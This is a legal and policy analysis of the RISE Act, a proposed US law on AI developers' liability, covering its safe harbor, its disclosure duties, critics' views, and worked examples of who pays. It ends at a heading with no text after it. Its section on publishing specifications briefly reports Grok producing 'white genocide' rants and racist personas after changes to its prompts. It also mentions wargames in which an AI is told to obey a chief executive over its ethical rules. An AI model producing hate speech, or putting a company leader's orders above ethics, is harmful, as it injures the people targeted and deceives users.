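# Reactions to Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act on AI liability

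## What the RISE Act offers AI developers and what it asks of them

US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act (S. 2081) on June 12, 2025, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect AI developers from private lawsuits that arise when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, relies on an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In exchange, developers would have to publish how they built and tested the product and what instructions they gave it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, advised on the draft. VentureBeat (2025) described the bill as the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield for AI developers with transparency about training and specifications.

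### Whom an injured client can sue now

Civil liability is the duty to pay compensation after losing a private lawsuit, as distinct from criminal punishment. In the United States, most of the rules about injuries are state law, much of it developed by judges case by case, so who has to pay can depend on the state.

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes a 2023 case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, in which physicians followed the output of a heart-screening program. The program classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects, and the patient died weeks later. The physicians were sued for malpractice, meaning failure to meet the standard of care, which courts generally judge by what other specialists would have done. The court let the claim go to trial on the allegation that the physicians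 should have scrutinized the program's result or reached the right answer independently.

The developer fared better against a claim of negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff who alleges negligence must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. According to *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that the developer had no such duty in interpreting scans and making diagnoses, because the software license left final responsibility for both with the clinic. Mello and Guha add another ground, that the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

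Other developers may not get the same result. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, and found that some courts had allowed negligence claims against developers to proceed. They expect developers' liability to keep varying by contract and state.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can also owe compensation for a defective product however careful it was, which lawyers call strict liability. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether software counts as a product. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that many courts have historically treated software as a service or as the expression of ideas, but that some have recently treated it as a product for certain functions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with a minor,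 a district court treated the chatbot as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects such as a lack of age verification, and dismissed the parts based on what the chatbot expressed. The suits over health-related AI that the Congressional Research Service surveyed were generally at an early stage in August 2026, with no findings on the merits. Most concern insurers or consumer apps, so they would give little guidance on a doctor who relied on a faulty tool.

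The press release from Senator Lummis's office, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), says current liability rules hold back innovation because they expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use AI tools responsibly. It adds that differing state standards discourage investment in AI for professional use.

Part of this has independent support. In a talk covered in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who wrote the 2024 brief with Neel Guha, said that uncertainty about downside risk affects the cost of capital, which in turn affects which innovations reach the public and at what price. She made a similar point about inconsistent early rulings in The Guardian's *AI could make it harder to establish blame for medical failings* (2025),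 though she also thought courts were well equipped to resolve the legal issues eventually.

None of that is an argument for immunity. Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals bargain for contracts under which developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse, which is nearly the reverse of what Lummis proposes. The reluctance they describe is among physicians and hospitals deciding whether to use AI tools. The RISE Act would remove some of the developer's liability but leave the physician's unchanged. It might make professional AI products cheaper to build or finance, but it is less clear that it would make nervous doctors more willing to use them.

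### What the protection covers

Section 4 of the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) offers AI developers a safe harbor, a legal protection that applies only if they meet stated conditions. A developer that meets them is immune from civil liability for "errors" that its AI product generates when a "learned professional" uses the product in providing professional services to a client. The scope of this immunity depends on how the bill defines its terms.

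The RISE Act defines a learned professional as someone who has specialized training or skill in a profession, holds a license or similar authorization from a federal or state authority, is bound by professional standards and a duty of care to clients, and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools", including AI products. The text does not make clear whether the requirement of independent judgment describes professions in general or tests what the person did in a particular case. If it tests conduct, a lawyer who files a chatbot's brief without reading it is not acting as a learned professional, and the developer's immunity depends on how well the lawyer did their job.

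An error is either of two things:

- an output, recommendation, action or material omission that is untrue, made up, misleading, deceptive or incomplete, in a way that a reasonable developer could expect to cause harm;
- a failure to perform a task that the product expressly or implicitly represents itself as able to perform.

The bill's mention of foreseeable harm is part of the definition of what developers are immune for, though it is easy to misread as a limit on the protection. Negligence suits ordinarily concern harm that a reasonable developer could have foreseen, and the safe harbor would remove liability for that harm.

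The definition of "developer" is also broad. It covers anyone who creates, trains or modifies an AI product, anyone who controls its design or intended uses, and anyone who sells it under their own brand, even if someone else built the underlying technology. A laboratory that trains a model and a medical software firm that sells a tool based on it could both qualify. Each would presumably have to meet the conditions separately, and the bill has no rule for a firm that has licensed a model but never seen the instructions used to train it.

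### What a developer must publish

Before it deploys the product, the developer must publicly release two documents, and it must maintain them continuously afterwards.

One requirement is a model card, a technical document that describes the product's training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors. The developer must describe these in line with industry standards and at least as rigorously as its industry peers do, so a thin model card may be enough if the whole industry publishes thin ones.

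The other is the model specification, which is the more unusual demand. It means the text or other configuration instructions that a developer supplies to set the product's base behavior, tone, constraints or goals, and that materially influence its outputs across users or sessions. The definition expressly includes:

- the system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's first message, and any other text or images that the product receives and the end user cannot see;
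- any "constitution" or similar guiding document used in training, including where one AI system trains another;
- the instructions and scoring guides for human raters whose feedback goes into training.

These disclosures would let a hospital's lawyers check, for example, whether a diagnostic assistant had instructions to sound confident or keep its answers short. Developers would not have to disclose model weights or source code, and the model card need only describe the sources of the training data.

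The developer may redact passages of the specification, but only to protect trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety. It must provide a written justification with each redaction, explaining why the passage is a trade secret.

Besides the two public documents, the developer must give learned professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's known limitations, its failure modes and the domains where its use is appropriate.

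The bill gives no agency a role, so nobody approves the model card or reviews the redactions in advance. A court would presumably decide whether the documents were good enough after an injured client sues and the developer claims immunity. The bill doesn't penalize a developer that publishes nothing. That developer remains under ordinary liability law, where it may still win, as the developer in *Sampson* did.

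### Serious fault and late updates

The Act gives no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct, even to a developer that has published everything. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and is a more serious fault than negligence. A developer would keep its immunity if it failed to catch a defect it should have caught, but not if it knew of a serious danger and shipped the product anyway.

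The rule on updates needs closer reading, because missing a deadline does not by itself cost a developer anything. Under section 4(c) the developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version of the product or discovers a new and material failure mode. It loses its immunity only if both of these are true:

1. It has not made the update by the deadline.
2. Its failure to do so "proximately causes" a harm that occurs after the deadline.

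In law, a proximate cause is one connected closely enough to a harm for someone to be held responsible for it, usually because the harm was foreseeable.

Suppose a developer discovers on March 1 that its tool for reading X-rays misses a certain kind of wrist fracture. It has until March 31 to update the documents, and does nothing. If the tool misses such a fracture on March 20, the developer keeps its immunity under this rule, since the deadline has not passed. If it misses one on April 10, and the doctor would have looked again had the documents carried a warning, the immunity is gone. But if on April 10 the tool instead mistakes a shadow on a lung for a tumor, a fault that the missing update would not have mentioned, the developer is late and still immune. (The patient of March 20 might try to show that leaving a known fault in place was reckless. That is a separate and harder argument.)

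The 30-day period also starts when the developer discovers a failure mode, even if a careful developer would have discovered it sooner. A new version can be in use for up to 30 days with documents that describe the old one.

Section 4(a) requires a developer to maintain its documents "continuously", so a plaintiff could argue that any late update breaches that condition, even if it caused no harm. A court would probably apply the more specific rule in 4(c) instead, because that rule would otherwise have almost no effect. It is also unclear how much immunity the developer would lose. The clause removes immunity "relating to an artificial intelligence product", which could mean only the claim over the harm that the late update caused, or every claim about that product.

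### State law, and whether this is "blanket immunity"

Most injury claims arise under state law, so a federal immunity would do little for developers unless it preempted, or overrode, that law. Section 4(d) does this by extending the immunity to state-law claims against developers who qualify for the safe harbor. The immunity does not cover claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation, or claims over conduct outside a professional's use of the product. Someone who asks a chatbot directly about a rash could therefore still sue its developer, and a suit like *Garcia* would be unaffected.

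Federal law already blocks some state injury claims over medical devices, but Mello and Guha describe that protection as covering certain devices that the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed and cleared. The Congressional Research Service notes that broad preemption of state law is less common in areas that states and the federal government have long regulated together, such as public health and consumer protection.

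"This legislation doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", Lummis said in the press release, pointing to the disclosure requirement and to licensed professionals' final responsibility for their advice and decisions. Her description is accurate, since the immunity has conditions, excludes recklessness, and does not apply to consumers' own use of AI. But when professionals use AI, developers who meet the conditions would not be liable for ordinary carelessness, and an injured patient might have only the doctor left to sue.

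The RISE Act has no operative clause stating that professionals keep a legal duty to verify an AI system's outputs and stand behind their advice, although the summary from Lummis's office says the bill clarifies this. The closest text is a finding in the preamble that professionals are obliged to understand the capabilities and limitations of their tools. The duty to check outputs would still come from existing professional and malpractice law.

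The bill's findings cover broader concerns than the rest of the bill. One refers to industry leaders' discussion of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental tasks) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them), which "could fundamentally reshape the society of the United States". Another mentions systems that may significantly affect the future of human civilization. Findings record Congress's reasons but create no duties. Section 4 contains no special rule for such systems, so a developer of very powerful AI would face the same conditions as the maker of a tax-preparation tool.

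### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Lummis introduced it. The American Institute of Physics's tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no action after introduction. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as in committee, with no linked hearings or amendments, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* shows no companion bill. The proposed effective date, December 1, 2025, passed a year ago.

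The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. Someone other than Lummis would have to reintroduce the RISE Act in the next Congress. She announced in December 2025 that she would not run again, saying she did not have "six more years" in her, according to Associated Press' *US senator from Wyoming won't seek reelection in 2026 in Republican stronghold* (2025). Harriet Hageman, a Republican House member, won the seat on November 3, according to Associated Press' *Republican Harriet Hageman wins election to U.S. Senate from Wyoming* (2026).

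Several later proposals in Congress would add to developers' responsibilities. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act after a September 2025 hearing on chatbot harms. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause (JD Supra, *Emerging Legal Challenges*). A year later, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

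## AI safety advocates: support for disclosure, doubts about a voluntary scheme

The AI Futures Project advised Senator Lummis's office on the draft. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely circulated scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. According to VentureBeat, he wrote on X that his team "tentatively endorse[s]" the bill, and he praised it for nudging companies toward transparency. *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, a June 2025 issue of the newsletter Transformer, also reports the consultation and the endorsement.

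VentureBeat paraphrased three objections from Kokotajlo: a company can keep its specification secret if it accepts liability, thirty days may be too long to wait for disclosure in a crisis, and companies may redact too much in the name of intellectual property.

### Why they want specifications published

The bill's sponsor presents disclosure mainly as help for professionals who use AI. The AI Futures Project gives other reasons for it in *Make The Prompt Public*. The essay begins with an incident in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered unrelated questions with rants about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's system prompt. The group argues that changing the prompt is the easiest way to bias a model, and that nobody could do this unnoticed if everyone could read the prompt.

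A more patient manipulator would bias the model during training. The company writes down the values it wants the model to have, researchers and AI systems turn that document into thousands of questions and answers, and weeks or months of training push the model toward the good answers. A bias introduced during this process would not show up in the prompt. The group thinks publishing the whole process is impractical, so it asks for disclosure of the governing document.

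Some of the feared abuses are commercial, such as a chatbot that recommends a sponsor's antidepressant to a sad user. Others are much larger. In some of the AI Futures Project's wargames about superintelligence, the outcome has depended on whether the specification tells the AI to obey the company's chief executive even when that violates its usual ethical rules. If people could read that instruction beforehand, they could object.

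A specification describes what the developer wanted the model to learn, which may differ from what it did learn. The AI Futures Project writes only that the model "hopefully" absorbs the specification. Publishing instructions also does not prevent bad ones. In July 2025, two months after xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, changes to the chatbot's instructions led it to adopt racist personas and produce hate speech.

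Few companies publish their system prompts voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic and xAI do, but finds no such transparency for frontier systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists Anthropic as the only major lab that does so. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools available to the model. The RISE Act's definition covers all text that the product receives and the user cannot see, so Anthropic would probably have to publish more than it does now to qualify for immunity.

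### A condition of immunity, not a duty

Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Kokotajlo also complained that the bill does not require companies to disclose the goals and values they try to give their AI systems. The complaint, as reported, looks mistaken, because the bill's definition of a model specification names both "goals" and constitutions and seems to cover almost any written statement of a model's intended values.

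But Kokotajlo is right about the word "require", because a developer that doesn't want immunity doesn't have to publish anything. His complaint about goals and values therefore repeats the first of his three objections, that companies can opt out.

### Which companies would take the offer

A company would presumably disclose only if the liability it avoided was worth more than the secrecy it gave up. Four yearly quantities are enough to work this out:

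- *P* is the liability it expects from professional use without immunity.
- *s* is the share of *P* that the safe harbor would remove. It is below 100% because immunity does not cover recklessness, for example.
- *U* is the liability it expects from consumer use.
- *C* is the cost of disclosure, including paperwork, lost trade secrets and embarrassment.

A company that stays secret expects to pay *P* + *U*. One that discloses expects to pay (1 − *s*)*P* + *U* + *C*. The second total is smaller when

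*sP* > *C*.

*U* appears in both totals and cancels out, because a company pays for harm to consumers whether it has disclosed or not.

Here are two invented companies, with figures chosen only for illustration:

| | Radiology software maker | Consumer chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability (*P*) | $10 million | $5 million |
| Share removed by immunity (*s*) | 80% | 80% |
| Consumer liability (*U*) | $0 | $300 million |
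| Cost of disclosure (*C*) | $2 million | $50 million |
| **Total if it stays secret** | **$10 million** | **$305 million** |
| **Total if it discloses** | **$4 million** | **$351 million** |

The radiology firm saves $6 million by disclosing. The chatbot company would lose $46 million, because it gives up $50 million worth of secrecy to avoid $4 million in claims. If its consumer liability doubled to $600 million, its total would rise by $300 million whether or not it disclosed, so it would still lose $46 million by disclosing. Consumer use might even discourage disclosure, because an injured consumer's lawyer could use a published specification as evidence, and that risk belongs in *C*.

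Kokotajlo's most serious objection is therefore to the opt-out, because the companies with the most embarrassing instructions have the most to lose by publishing them and are the least likely to do so. Using Grok on X does not make someone the client of a doctor or lawyer, so the bill would have given xAI no reason to publish the prompt behind the South Africa incident. It would also do nothing about a powerful system that a laboratory used only for its own research.

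The bill would still have some effect. A company that already publishes most of its specification has a low *C*, and might publish the rest for a modest saving. General-purpose models also have many professional users, so their developers may fear malpractice-sized claims more than the invented chatbot company does. But courts have already let some developers off without a safe harbor, which lowers *P*.

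A company could also seek protection for only some of its products. The conditions apply to each "artificial intelligence product", a term the bill does not define, so a developer might publish the prompt of its edition for lawyers and keep the consumer edition's prompt secret. But if it trained both on the same constitution, it would have to publish that constitution to protect the lawyers' edition, and the public would also learn something about the consumer edition.

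### Thirty days

VentureBeat describes Kokotajlo's second worry as a 30-day gap between a release and the required disclosure. The 30 days apply only to later updates, not to a product's first release.

That only partly answers the objection, since much of what AI companies release is a new version of something they already sell. The bill also does not define "version". A company could put a far more capable model into an existing assistant, call it a new version and take the 30 days. It could also argue that editing the system prompt does not create a new version and so would not start the 30-day period. Prompts change often. The Future of Life Institute counted four updates to the published prompt of one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 3.5.

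A single deadline is a poor fit for documents that take different amounts of time to prepare. A developer may need several weeks to work out why a diagnostic tool misses certain fractures and describe the problem accurately, but it can publish a new prompt in minutes because the prompt is already a text file. Congress could keep the 30-day deadline for failure modes and require developers to publish prompt changes immediately, which would address most of Kokotajlo's concern and add little work.

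### Redactions

The bill already limits redactions to trade secrets unrelated to safety, which is part of what Kokotajlo asks for. He also wants companies to explain why each redaction serves the public interest.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose an AI product for financial advisers is instructed to mention the funds of the developer's business partners first. The instruction is commercially valuable and competitors don't know it, so the developer could plausibly call it a trade secret. The developer could also say that the instruction is unrelated to safety, another word the bill leaves undefined. But an adviser's clients would want to know about the instruction, and the developer would struggle to explain how hiding it served the public.

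The bill is stricter than the AI Futures Project wants on redacting dangerous information. If a specification listed bomb-making techniques that the model must never mention, the group would let the company black out the list, provided it explained why outsiders should trust the redaction. For example, independent experts could confirm that the passage contained nothing else. The RISE Act has no exception for dangerous information, so a developer with such a list would have to publish it, remove it from the specification, or give up immunity.

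Enforcement is weaker because the bill does not say who receives the written justifications for redactions, and nobody would check them until an injured client sued.

### Disclosure without outside audits

Cointelegraph also reported comments from Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that did not endorse the bill. He called the bill a constructive first step but warned that model cards without outside audits may give a false sense of security.

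This concern would remain even if every developer published everything. A model card contains the developer's own test results, which can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose a company tests a sepsis-detection tool on records from large city hospitals and correctly reports that it catches 95% of cases. The tool might do much worse in a rural clinic with older equipment. An auditor with access to it could check for this, but a doctor reading the model card would see only the 95% figure.

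The AI Futures Project expects ordinary corporate law to deter most lies in disclosures, and it wants whistleblower protection for employees who reveal that a company trains its AI on a secret specification. Neither would help with the sepsis tool, because that case involves no lie.

*The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, from Bullock's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a broader version of the argument. It argues that outsiders currently can't verify what models can do, test them robustly for risks or compare them meaningfully. It also describes "documentation drift", in which a developer keeps updating a model until the published documents no longer match it. The RISE Act's update rule addresses drift in principle, but a developer that updates its documents late loses its immunity only if the missing update causes harm.

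Lawsuits would provide some checking, but they would come late and cover only products that had hurt someone who could afford to sue or find a lawyer to take the case.

Some advocates would go well beyond audits. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* treats direct access to models as perhaps the most important form of transparency, on the grounds that people learn much more from using a model than from reading evaluation results. Its most far-reaching proposal would open nearly all AI research to the public, including algorithms and code, which is far more than the model card and specification that the RISE Act asks for.

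### Later proposals for mandatory disclosure and audits

Several later proposals would compel disclosure or audits. The RISE Act did not necessarily inspire them, because safety advocates were already asking for both. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher who later worked in the White House, had proposed four transparency and whistleblower requirements in a TIME article. They discussed these requirements in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*.

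Ball's own draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), removes the opt-out for the developers it covers. It would require developers to publish a model specification if they make a language model designed primarily for children, or if they have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and minors might foreseeably use their products. The specification would have to state the system's goals, its inviolable rules and how it resolves conflicting instructions. The Federal Trade Commission could seek civil penalties from developers that didn't comply.

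This requirement would cover almost the opposite set of companies from the RISE Act. The hypothetical chatbot company would have to publish if it had enough users, but the radiology firm would not. Developers would get no immunity from injury claims in return, though the draft would stop states from imposing certain new rules on them for three years.

Ball's draft also differs on the other points in dispute. Developers would have to update the specification before making material changes to features or intended use, instead of within 30 days afterwards. They could redact information to protect public safety and national security as well as trade secrets, which would cover the list of bomb-making techniques, but they would have to justify the redaction and keep an unredacted copy for five years. The draft is weaker on audits. Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI research over three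 years would have to state in a published safety framework when and how they will use independent assessors, but that section doesn't require them to use any. The draft is Ball's private proposal and names no congressional sponsor.

In the House, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) would also require disclosure. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) goes further on outside checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced it with other members on July 23, 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill's requirements grow with the developer's size and include model cards, independent audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

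That would meet Bullock's objection for the largest developers. It may do less to meet Kokotajlo's, because the sponsors' list of duties, as Ripon Advance reports it, does not mention model specifications. The bill also lacks the earlier proposal's whistleblower protections, which the AI Futures Project considers important for keeping companies honest about their published specifications. Auditors can also give false security if they depend on the companies they check, and the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report on their independence every year.

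Illinois's SB 315, the AI Safety Measures Act, requires third-party audits of frontier AI laboratories, according to CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs*. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors count SB 315 among the state laws their bill would override, so the federal bill could replace one audit requirement with another.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, is more like the RISE Act because it would have shielded AI companies from liability if they met transparency requirements. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* calls those requirements "very basic" and quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (a different Bullock) calling the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time." OpenAI first endorsed the bill, then told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield.

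The federal bills have little time left. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pushing in August for a September committee session to amend the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor by September 17. Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

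Like the RISE Act, H.R. 8094 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse with this Congress unless they become law first. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), and many of them have promised to investigate AI companies.

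## Does the bill shift too much risk onto professionals and patients?

Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, told Cointelegraph in June 2025 that the RISE Act was "timely and needed". But he also said that it puts most of the risk on the professionals who use AI and requires only transparency from developers.

Cointelegraph also reported a harsher charge, that the bill is a "giveaway" to AI companies. It attributed the word to unnamed critics, not to Ekbia, and pointed to a post on Democratic Underground, a left-of-center forum. In that post, *New GOP bill would protect AI companies from lawsuits*, highplainsdem (2025) expected the disclosures to amount to little, perhaps just a warning that language models make things up and that users must check every result. The bill requires much more than that. The post is more persuasive when it points out that companies sell AI tools as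 a way to save time, since people in a hurry are less likely to check the output carefully. The developer would profit from the promised speed while others bore the losses from missed errors.

Trial lawyers have an interest in a bill that limits whom they can sue, but their main association, the American Association for Justice, had higher priorities. In *The House version of the "big, beautiful bill" would block consumer protections*, its chief executive, Lipsen (2025), told members in July 2025 about the association's campaign against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but did not mention the RISE Act. Lipsen's *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity* (2026) does not mention it either. The association may not have thought the bill was worth the effort because it had no cosponsors.

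Politico's *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?* describes an earlier safe harbor suggested by Representative Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican. It would have protected doctors and the AI products they use if both joined a program that tracked patients' outcomes. Sean Domnick, a trial lawyer, objected that when people get absolution from responsibility, "everyday people bear the brunt of it". Murphy's idea was riskier for patients than the RISE Act in one way, since it would have shielded doctors too. But it also made protection conditional on tracking patients' outcomes, which the RISE Act does not require.

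*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes, found physicians divided over whether they or developers should be liable for decisions made with AI. It found only four studies on liability and three on malpractice, from several countries.

### What vendors' contracts already do

Professionals already carry much of this risk. According to Silvertooth (2026), in *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, the terms of service for psychiatrists' AI tools typically make the user responsible for all clinical decisions. Silvertooth, a psychiatrist, served on Texas Medical Board expert panels that considered what the physician knew and documented and what a prudent physician would have done, and the vendor's disclaimer was no defense.

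Silvertooth complains that a doctor who signs off on a finished AI note gets "a reviewer's liability without the conditions a real reviewer would have". Those conditions include the underlying records and enough time to compare them. The RISE Act would give the doctor better information about the tool but wouldn't provide more time to use that information.

The bill would change more for patients than for clinicians. A vendor's contract binds the clinician who accepted it but not the patient, who can therefore try to sue the vendor directly, although in *Sampson* the license helped persuade the court that the developer owed no duty. The RISE Act would bar that claim in every state against developers that qualify for immunity.

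The immunity would also affect people who were never the professional's clients, because the bill does not limit it to clients' lawsuits. If an engineer relies on a faulty AI calculation and a footbridge collapses, the developer would apparently be immune from injured pedestrians' claims as well.

### Outputs that developers cannot control

The lawyer Felix Shipkevich told Cointelegraph that developers need the immunity because they could otherwise face unlimited liability for outputs they have no practical way to control.

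This argument has some merit. A radiologist's bad habit harms the patients of one practice, while a flaw in a popular tool can harm patients in hundreds of hospitals at once. The developer also can't inspect each output before a doctor acts on it.

But negligence law does not require a developer to control every output. A developer that tested its product, fixed known faults and warned users about the rest should win a negligence suit even if the product made a serious mistake. Shipkevich's worry fits strict liability much better, because a careful company can still lose under that standard. Congress could abolish strict liability for professional AI tools and still allow negligence suits, but the RISE Act protects developers from both.

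The bill's definition of "error" makes the mismatch worse because it depends partly on harm that a reasonable developer could foresee. A developer may foresee a harm but be unable to prevent it. Every developer knows that language models sometimes invent legal citations, and none can promise that its own model never will. But suppose a company never tests its tumor detector on images from a common brand of scanner, and the detector fails on them in a way that a cheap test would have caught. If the company did not know about the danger, skipping the test was probably negligent rather than reckless, so the Act would protect it.

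A narrower version of Shipkevich's argument still holds. Even a careful developer has to pay lawyers to prove that it was careful. Immunity could end some lawsuits early, but it would not end all of them, because a plaintiff could still argue that the model card was less rigorous than others in the industry, that a redaction hid safety information, or that the developer was reckless.

### A missed tumor

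An example with invented figures shows who would bear the loss. A radiologist uses an AI tool to help read a scan. Both miss a tumor, and the delay in treatment costs the patient $2 million. A jury would assign 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the radiologist. Both can pay, and the court allows the claim against the developer.

Without the RISE Act, the developer's share is $1.2 million and the radiologist's is $800,000, so the patient recovers everything.

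Under the Act, the result depends on how the state treats the fault of someone who can't be sued, which the bill doesn't address. Arizona generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. Its comparative fault statute, section 12-2506, also requires juries to consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the injury, including people the plaintiff could not have sued. The developer would still be assigned 60% of the fault but owe nothing, and the patient would recover $800,000. In *Carroll v. Whitney* (2000), a malpractice case, Tennessee's Supreme Court similarly allowed the jury to assign fault to resident physicians who were immune as state employees.

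Massachusetts is among the states that keep joint and several liability, under which one defendant can owe the whole sum. The patient could collect all $2 million from the radiologist there. A defendant who pays more than its share can ordinarily seek partial repayment, called contribution, from the others at fault. But contribution is usually available only from parties who are liable to the victim, and an immune developer is not liable.

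Now suppose the radiologist was careful, but the tumor was so faint that most competent radiologists would have missed it, and the developer had sold the tool as able to catch exactly this kind of tumor. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that a radiologist who met the standard of care, as this one did, is not liable for malpractice. The 60–40 split no longer applies, and all the fault lies with the developer.

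| | Radiologist pays | Developer pays | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at fault, no RISE Act | $800,000 | $1.2 million | $2 million |
| Both at fault, RISE Act, each owes only its share | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Both at fault, RISE Act, one can owe the whole | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Careful radiologist, no RISE Act | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Careful radiologist, RISE Act | $0 | $0 | **$0** |

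Ekbia's criticism is right about states like Massachusetts, where the radiologist pays $1.2 million more. In states like Arizona, the radiologist pays the same as before and the patient bears the difference. Patients whose radiologist was careful fare worst, because no one they can still sue did anything wrong.

In a real case, the patient could recover less in either state. If the Massachusetts radiologist had only $1 million of insurance and few other assets, the patient might never collect the rest. In Arizona, the radiologist's lawyer would have a strong incentive to blame the software, and its developer would not be in court to defend it. If the jury then raised the developer's share of the fault to 80%, the patient's recovery would fall to $400,000.

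### Whether a doctor's oversight helps

Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, told Cointelegraph that AI liability needs clear and unified standards. The RISE Act would unify the standards only for developers. States would still set malpractice law and the rules for dividing fault, so a radiologist who missed a tumor could owe $800,000 in one state and $2 million for the same mistake in another.

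Abbott also said that a doctor's oversight of AI sometimes makes results worse. This is a problem for the bill, which relies on professionals' judgment to catch the AI's mistakes.

A 2024 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* gives the claim some support. They asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases, half with access to the language model GPT-4 and half with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it. The doctors with access were evidently overruling good answers or not asking for them. However, the trial used written cases rather than patients and gave the doctors no training in how to use the model.

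In cancer screening, however, AJMC (2026), a news site on managed care, reports that AI systems working alone have shown lower sensitivity than radiologists, meaning that they may find fewer cancers, though AI can help as an assistant. "Sometimes" seems the right word for Abbott's claim, and whether AI or a professional does better will depend on the task and the model.

Liability also affects how doctors oversee AI. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues found that people judge radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality that an AI system detected. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, a later experiment with 282 mock jurors tested a remedy: having the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterward. In both versions of the case,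 the AI correctly flagged a CT scan as abnormal and the radiologist disagreed. The share of jurors who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist read the scan only once and 52.9% when the radiologist read it twice, which is close to the 56.3% for a case without AI.

A radiologist who wrongly overrules the software is in more legal trouble than one who never had it. Deferring to it is also risky. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that physicians who negligently follow a flawed recommendation can face a malpractice suit, and warns that the fear of being sued for ignoring AI may push them to defer against their own judgment. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls the position "no-win". Reading every scan twice might help, but it would use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. The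 RISE Act leaves all of these pressures on the doctor, while the developer would have less to lose from a tool that is hard to check.

### Chatbots used without a professional

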